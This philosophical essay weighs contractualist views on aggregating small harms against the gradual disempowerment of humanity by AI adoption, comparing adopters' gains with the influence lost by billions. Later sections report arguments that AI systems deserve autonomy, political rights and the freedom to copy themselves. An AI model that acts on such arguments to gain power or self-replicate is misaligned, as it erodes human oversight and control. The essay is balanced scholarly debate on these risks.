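Other philosophers say that we should contribute because we would be taking part in something good that people do together. Nefsky doubts that this reason is enough on its own. If your pint of water is useless to the thirsty men, it is hard to see how pouring it in counts as doing your part. If it counts only because it expresses concern, you could express that concern by holding up a banner and keep the water. Nefsky thinks we must first show that the pint can help, and argues that an act can help to bring about a result without making the difference by itself.

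### Living under a principle

Contractualists can also deal with the problem by appealing to Scanlon's test, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, is about principles "for the general regulation of behaviour". People can therefore object to what it would be like to live under a principle, not only to what one act does to them. If a principle lets anyone save an hour by taking a minute from everyone else, and 100,000 people use it, each member of the population can complain of losing 69 days. This complaint belongs to one person, so even someone who thinks that losses never add up across people can accept it.

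We have to add up the gains in the same way. Suppose that *n* people take advantage of the principle and each performs the act *k* times. Each of them gains 60 × *k* minutes, and everyone in the population loses *n* × *k* minutes.

Loss to each member ÷ gain to each user = (*n* × *k*) / (60 × *k*) = *n*/60

The number of acts each person performs changes gains and losses in the same proportion, so the comparison depends on how many people use the principle. If more than 60 do, each member of the population loses more than any user gains, and pairwise comparison rules the practice out. With a relevance threshold of one tenth, the losses begin to count once there are six users. But if one person performs all 100,000 acts, that person gains more than eleven years, while everyone else loses 69 days. Each loss is only a sixtieth of the gain, so pairwise comparison and limited aggregation would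 both allow the acts, even though the population loses about 190,000 years in total. Adding up losses within each life therefore can't replace adding them across people when the gains also accumulate in a single life.

Scanlon points out that the burdens of complying with a principle accumulate too. Rescuing a child from a pond once may be only a small burden, but a duty to rescue children could be very burdensome if you often walked past a pond where they played unsupervised. That burden gives you a reason to object if nobody takes steps to put up a fence or hire a lifeguard, but Scanlon doesn't conclude that you may let a child drown.

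We may count 100,000 lost minutes against a principle only if people would really perform about that many acts under it. Without this limit, the approach would forbid far too much, since almost anything would be harmful if everyone did it. For example, if everyone drove through Harvard Square at five every Wednesday morning, there would be a terrible traffic jam. Scanlon answers that we should ask what would happen if everyone accepted convenience or habit as a good enough reason to drive there at that hour. Hardly anyone would want to, so there would be no jam.

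### Established norms and missing ones

In his 2025 paper, Scanlon says he had overlooked how often these cases depend on conventions. Being hurt or deceived is objectionable whatever norms other people accept, so his new account doesn't excuse the torturers. But he now thinks that many acts that do harm only in combination are wrong because they violate a norm that protects everyone.

He relies on the Principle of Established Practices, which applies when we need some practice to avoid a result that each of us has strong reason not to want. If people widely accept such a practice, and it isn't unfair or more burdensome than necessary, it is wrong not to comply. For example, a single violation of a norm against damaging the ozone layer has only trivial effects. But the accumulated harm to each person from many violations explains why we need the norm, and the norm explains why the single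 violation is wrong.

This also explains why it makes sense to ask "What if everybody did that?" only when most people are refraining because they recognize the harm that would otherwise follow. Someone who ignores the norm then benefits from their restraint. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lawn will survive as long as 90% of people keep off it. A principle that let only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass would not harm the lawn, but others could still reject it as disrespectful.

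Scanlon thinks that if no norm exists, people must help to establish one. When there are several ways to prevent the harm and people are following none of them, he says that silently adopting one is no better than doing nothing. People should make it known that they think a norm is needed and that they are willing to comply, perhaps by publicly setting an example. Even when the solution is obvious, such as not polluting a river, he thinks that private compliance is not enough. He leaves open how much each person must do, but thinks it is wrong to give no weight to the reasons for getting a norm accepted.

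Private compliance does seem insufficient, but it can still do some good. In the example of the lost minutes, someone who quietly stops saves every member of the population a minute, whatever others do. Kahn (2023) gives such restraint a larger role in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*. She agrees that people's main duty is to work towards a collective solution, usually through government, because a government can share out the burdens fairly and make it likely that others will comply. But a collective solution can take a long time. If serious harm is close and people could still prevent it by holding back, she thinks they have a duty to do so in the meantime.

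Kahn illustrates this duty with three chemicals that are harmless alone but together produce a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release the first chemical into a lake, thirty the second and forty the third. If the twenty all stopped, there would be no gas. But Kahn would ask all ninety to stop, because asking only the twenty would be unfair and a single refusal among them would still lead to the deaths. Suppose each person asked has a 5% chance of ignoring the request, independently of the others. The chance of a disaster is then about 64% if we ask only the twenty and about 44% if we ask everyone. Asking everyone is safer, but the remaining risk shows why Kahn wants an authority that can enforce a rule.

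Before we call a loss small, then, we should ask whether it comes from one act or from the whole practice. Sometimes the total is small too. If a television station had to interrupt a match for fifteen minutes once every ten years to free a technician like Jones, someone who watched for sixty years would lose an hour and a half, which is slight compared with an hour of agony. If it happened every evening, however, each viewer would lose about ninety hours a year. The station should still free the technician each time, but the viewers and the technicians could reasonably object if it did nothing to make the transmitter room safer.

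## Can small losses of influence for billions outweigh large gains to AI adopters?

Replacing people with artificial intelligence (AI) may be another practice that does serious harm even though each instance does very little. When one firm replaces its accountants with an AI system, people outside the firm lose almost nothing, but if most firms, publishers and government offices replace their staff this way, everyone could lose influence over what their economy, culture and government do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power, and that people might never regain their influence.

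Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and workers spend much of their pay on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. An ideology tends to die out if it ruins the communities that believe in it. If AI systems did the work of employees, soldiers and writers, institutions would no longer need people in these ways. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in that position to states that live on oil money and can neglect their citizens because they hardly need their taxes.

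People also can't easily use one institution to repair another. If AI takes away most people's wages, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay prosperous but lose their share of control, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

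| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay well off but direct a shrinking share of investment and spending | People struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities |
| Culture | Human art thrives, but AI systems make most of what people read and watch | People can't follow the culture around them, and it manipulates them |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but voters decide very little | The government ignores or suppresses its citizens |

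Their example of relative disempowerment is many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them.

People can hand over a task without losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules and take back authority. The danger is that they lose those ways for good, which could happen even if they remained numerous and prosperous. A hospital that lets an AI system read its X-rays gives up little influence as long as its doctors can overrule or replace the system, but it gives up much more once nobody there knows how to read an X-ray.

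### Who gains?

An AI adopter is a person, firm or state that gains by using AI in place of people. These gains differ greatly in moral weight. A patient who will live 20 more healthy years thanks to an AI-designed drug has a very strong claim. A firm's extra profit matters only for how it benefits the people who receive it. If $1 billion goes to ten million pension savers, each gets $100. If it all goes to an already rich founder, it improves one life by much less than you would expect from the amount.

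We may be able to satisfy both the patient's claim and other people's claims to keep their influence. A laboratory can use AI to search for drugs while voters keep control of their government and human judges keep their jobs. The claims conflict only if protecting people's influence leaves the patient worse off, for example because human reviewers take years to check each result. Someone who cites cures to defend automating nearly everything therefore has to show that the cures require that much automation.

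The studies reviewed in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) have mixed findings on who has gained from AI so far. In professional writing and customer support, AI raised productivity most among weaker or less experienced workers. Among firms that invest in AI, the larger ones have had most of the growth. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that people took up chatbots rapidly, but earnings and recorded hours hardly changed in the first years. There is evidence of employment losses in US districts that adopted AI and of gains among higher-skilled workers in Europe. All these findings concern early systems, and they measure pay and productivity, which can rise while influence falls.

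Many adopters are ordinary workers, who could also be among the losers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states that hold back to lose out to those that don't, so part of an adopter's gain is just not falling behind.

When the same people gain and lose, we may not need to add up losses across people. Suppose each of a hundred people can gain 20 days of free time by adopting AI, but each adoption takes one day from all hundred, including the adopter. Someone who adopts alone is 19 days better off. If everyone adopts, each person gains 20 days and loses 100, so everyone ends up 80 days worse off. We can see that this is bad without weighing one person's loss against another's. The dispute about aggregation matters when some adopters end up much better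 off and most other people end up slightly worse off.

### Can we add up influence?

Influence over a decision has no fixed total, so what AI adopters gain need not equal what other people lose. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, distinguish a voter's influence from the share of a fixed prize that the voter can expect to win. They think that researchers on voting mistakenly treated influence as a share of a fixed total for decades.

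In 1946 Lionel Penrose in effect proposed measuring a person's influence by the chance that their vote decides the result when everyone else votes at random. In a committee of three under majority rule, a member's vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. If the committee requires unanimity, a member's vote is decisive only when the other two both vote in favour, which happens a quarter of the time. Moving from majority rule to unanimity therefore halves every member's influence, and nobody gains what the others lose. A measure that treats power as a share of a prize gives each member a third under both rules, so it does not reflect this loss.

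Each citizen in a large democracy also has very little influence to lose by Penrose's measure. If a million people vote at random, each person's chance of deciding the result is about one in 1,250. If a company then gains control of 3,000 additional votes and always casts them together, the side it backs wins about 99.9% of the time, because one side rarely leads by as many as 3,000 among the million citizens. Each citizen's chance of deciding the result falls by about 99%, to roughly one in 113,000.

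Each citizen's chance of casting the decisive vote has fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the majority of citizens used to win every time, and now it wins only when the company happens to agree with it, which is about half the time. Real voters don't toss coins, so we shouldn't take the exact figures seriously, but they do suggest that the fall in one citizen's chance of casting the decisive vote is the wrong thing to measure. Every citizen now lives in a place where the public has lost control, and each can object to that on their own behalf, without adding up losses across people.

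We also can't measure one person's influence without knowing about other people. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, a post about a new measure by the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, explains that members of a permanent minority can have less voting power than others with equally weighted votes because fewer people are on their side.

Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, call influence a positional good, meaning that its value to you depends on how much other people have. Having one vote makes you a dictator if nobody else has any, but gives you the least influence if everybody else has two. An AI adopter who gains influence can therefore make other people's influence less valuable without taking any of it away.

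Bengtson and Nielsen also ask whether people should have an equal say with one another or only enough of a say. They favour the second, partly because people have an equal say even when nobody has any. This matters for gradual disempowerment, because if AI systems took over government and left every human powerless, people would still be each other's equals. Of the two demands, only the demand for enough of a say explains what would be wrong with that.

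Many defenders of equality reply that its purpose isn't to distribute amounts of influence. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that democracy is justified by giving people what they want. Daniel Wodak, in the *Philosophical Review*, holds that a state should treat its citizens as equal coauthors of the law, with equal respect and responsiveness to each. On views like these, someone who loses influence has an objection that we can't measure in healthy years, and which resembles the complaint against a principle that assigns burdens by race. The objection is strongest when a few people keep control of the AI systems that govern everybody else.

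*Political Quality* (2009), by contrast, argues that we should accept unequal political input if that increases input overall. An adopter could appeal to this argument if AI gave everyone more say but gave adopters the most. The adopter could not use it if most people ended up with less say than before.

Influence may also matter because it protects people. Someone who never votes still benefits from living under a government that needs voters, taxpayers and soldiers. On this view, losing influence may do people no harm for years, but it makes a disaster more likely or harder to escape.

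### A formula for human power

Even though influence has no fixed total, we can still define a total for AI systems to protect. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do this by measuring a person's power in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty between two goals has one bit of power, someone who can choose between four has two, and each doubling adds another bit. They combine different people's power as follows:

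Total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*), over all people

Here *I* is a person's power, and *ξ* > 0 sets how much extra weight goes to people with little power. As someone becomes more powerful, their term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so further gains to them count for less and less. Heitzig and Potham chose this shape because their main worry is that people will lose power.

One result is that no gains to a limited number of people can make up for some losses to one person. If one person goes from one bit to none, no gains to *k* others who start with one bit each can make up for this, as long as *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. With *ξ* = 1, this protects the person against gains to one other person. To protect them against gains to 8 billion others, *ξ* has to be about 33.

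But small losses add up without limit. Suppose everyone starts with the same power, *ξ* is 1, and 10,000 adopters become arbitrarily powerful. The total still falls if each of 8 billion other people loses about two millionths of a bit. This is full aggregation with a strong preference for the less powerful. It therefore avoids sacrificing the many to a few adopters, but it would also let enough tiny losses outweigh the loss of one person's last remaining choice.

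Ruan instead treats value as "non-compensatory at critical thresholds". This suggests that no amount of extra output could make up for people's control over their own lives falling below a critical level. Such a limit protects people from losing most of their influence, but it gives no guidance on losses that leave everyone well above it.

### Three descriptions of the loss

To compare lost influence with a cure, we have to measure both in the same unit. Suppose that 10,000 adopters will each gain 20 healthy years, or 200,000 years in all, and that 8 billion people will each lose some influence. Suppose also that everyone starts equally well off, so the strength of a claim depends only on the years at stake. The relevance threshold is one tenth, as before. These figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on how we describe the loss.

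| What each of the 8 billion loses | Total loss | Full aggregation | Pairwise comparison | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes | 800,000 years | The many | The adopters | The adopters |
| (b) Five years | 40 billion years | The many | The adopters | The many |
| (c) A shared 1% risk of losing 40 years, discounted to 0.4 years | 3.2 billion years on average | The many | The adopters | The adopters |
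| (c) The same risk, with the 40 years not discounted | 3.2 billion years on average | The many | The many | The many |

In (a), the 8 billion together lose four times as much as the adopters gain. But each person's loss is 1/200,000 of an adopter's gain, so limited aggregation doesn't count these losses. In (b), each person's loss is five years, a quarter of an adopter's 20-year gain, so the losses count and easily outweigh the gains. Pairwise comparison still favours the adopters, because each of them has more at stake than any one of the 8 billion.

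Full aggregation favours the many if each of them loses more than about 13 minutes. Limited aggregation favours them only if each loses at least two years, and pairwise comparison only if each loses more than 20. So two people who agree that everyone will lose a year can still disagree about whether to stop the adopters.

In (c), there is a 1% chance that everyone loses 40 years, and otherwise nobody does. On the ex ante view, which is based on people's prospects, each person has an expected loss of 0.4 years. The ex post view, which is based on what happens to the eventual victims, gives the same figure if we discount their complaints by the 1% chance that there will be any victims. If each person instead faced a separate 1% risk, about 80 million people would almost certainly lose 40 years each, and an ex post contractualist would hardly discount their complaints. Gradual disempowerment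 is closer to a shared risk, since everyone depends on the same economy and often on the same government.

Not discounting the 40 years for probability, as in the last row, would give a one-in-a-billion risk the same weight as a certainty. Francis's rule gives the many a better argument because it applies the relevance test before discounting. A claim to 40 years is relevant to a claim to 20, so all 8 billion claims count, and their 3.2 billion expected years outweigh the adopters' 200,000.

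The strength of the adopters' claims matters as much as the size of the loss. Suppose they gain extra profit instead of a cure, and the money is worth half a healthy year to each of them. The discounted loss of 0.4 years is then well above a tenth of the gain, so limited aggregation favours the many. It does so whenever each adopter gains four years or less. Pairwise comparison still narrowly favours the adopters, because half a year is more than 0.4 years.

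None of the three descriptions fits every case. A single firm's decision to adopt AI looks like (a), but 50,000 such decisions, each taking 53 minutes from everybody, would add up to the five years each person loses in (b). If each decision benefited a different 10,000 adopters, 500 million people would gain 20 years each, but the total loss would still be four times the total gain. Description (c) fits the idea of influence as insurance. If people stayed as healthy and prosperous as before and lost only their share of control, they might lose no healthy years.

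### The declining aristocracy

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, thinks such a loss of control could be good. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making declines but people keep their property and legal rights. Landowning aristocrats dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost that position within a century or two, but many prospered because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense, and some invested in industry. Barnett suggests that people could likewise benefit from an economy that AI increasingly runs.

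This comparison shows that a group can lose relative influence while its members become better off. It is less reassuring about people who become unnecessary. The factory owners and workers who displaced the aristocracy needed food and breathable air as much as the aristocrats did. They also lived under governments that still depended on human soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments could stop depending on people in this way. Barnett excludes theft and an unliveable climate from what he calls peaceful disempowerment, so his moral argument doesn't establish how likely disempowerment is to be peaceful. He separately argues that AI systems would have less reason to turn violent if the law let them pursue their own goals.

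Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett's post, points to another difference. The aristocracy's share of wealth fell because other people earned wages. It would be much harder for AI systems to gain wealth this way, because anyone could make more copies of them, and competition among the copies would push their wages down to what it costs to run them. If Finnveden is right, the comparison with the aristocracy fails, but people also have less reason to fear that AI systems will become rich at their expense.

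Barnett's other argument is that AI systems may have claims of their own. We let children grow up, acquire adult freedoms and become powerful, and he sees no reason to refuse the same to an AI system with a sufficiently sophisticated mind just because it isn't biological. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which counts the satisfaction of preferences whoever has them, and he expects advanced AI systems to have rich preferences. He still favours granting AI systems freedoms cautiously and in steps. The Irish Times' *Meet the philosopher who thinks AI ought to have the same moral rights as humans* (2025) reports a similar view from Will Ratoff of Trinity College Dublin. Ratoff thinks AI equivalent to humans ought, other things being equal, to be free to vote, run for office and copy itself, but he adds that copying could be too dangerous for people.

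If AI systems have claims, the adopters are no longer the only ones who gain. Suppose more freedom would be worth one healthy year to each of 40 billion AI systems. Their claims would then match the total loss in (b). Under limited aggregation they would also be relevant, since one year is a fifth of five. Anyone who adds up claims then has to say whether a company that makes a billion copies of an AI system creates a billion new claims against everyone else. Finnveden raises a version of this problem about money. If a state promised every AI system a basic income, anyone could bankrupt it by making enough copies. If AI systems could vote, anyone could multiply votes in the same way. This is a strong reason to regulate copying before giving AI systems political rights, but it doesn't show that they have no claims.

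### Doubts about the scenario

Other critics question whether people would lose their influence in this way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own land, shares and companies, and that AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned good wages, governments could tax more than half and give the money to people. As long as people had most of the money, they would also decide what the culture industry sold, even if AI produced it.

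Only a small fraction of people own much capital, however, so the notes' author expects power to concentrate in a few hands. If we learn to make AI systems do what their owners want, the author doesn't see why the few dozen people who control the leading companies and states would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, when AI advisers could warn them and help them cooperate. The author guesses that losing control this way is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that pursue their own goals.

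This is a serious objection to the claim that everybody would lose influence, but it barely strengthens the adopters' side of the comparison. If a few thousand people keep control, nearly 8 billion others still lose influence. They also have a new complaint, that other people now stand above them.

The author adds that a gradual danger gives us time to respond, whereas a coup might not. That is true only while people can still respond. In the example with 3,000 controlled votes, citizens who noticed the problem afterwards couldn't simply vote to end it.

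In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but not feedback that would slow it, and that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret new technologies, form movements and fight over them, so the future may branch or change direction.

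Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and coordinate, and explain why AI might make this harder. But Jedlička is right that we can't tell from a list of pressures which side will win. His argument gives us reason to think that a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, and so that the risk in (c) is smaller. That doesn't mean people are safer overall, because he also expects that AI could provoke major social conflict, which could also deprive people of healthy years.

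### Facts and values

Evidence could settle much of this dispute by showing how much work AI takes over, who receives the income, whether people resist in time and whether they can reverse a change they regret. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

How much such evidence matters depends on one's moral view. If a catastrophe would take 40 years from everyone and we discount that loss by its probability, limited aggregation favours the many once the risk reaches 5%, so someone who holds this view and revises their estimate from 4% to 6% should change sides. Pairwise comparison favours the many only if the risk is above 50%, so most of this evidence won't affect the result. Full aggregation favours the many at any risk above about one in 1.6 million,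 so it hardly matters whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

No measurement can settle which of these views is right, or whether influence matters apart from what it brings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and Barnett both describe a future where people are prosperous but have little influence. The first treats this as an existential danger if people can never regain their influence, while Barnett thinks it might be a better world. Even if they agreed on almost every fact about that future, they could disagree about whether to prevent it.

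Some questions are partly factual and partly moral. Whether AI systems have claims depends on what their minds are like and on what kind of mind it takes to have a claim. Whether to hand decisions to an AI system we can trust is also partly factual and partly moral. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Tests might show that the AI system makes better decisions than people do, but someone who thinks everybody is entitled to enough of a say could accept the results and still refuse.
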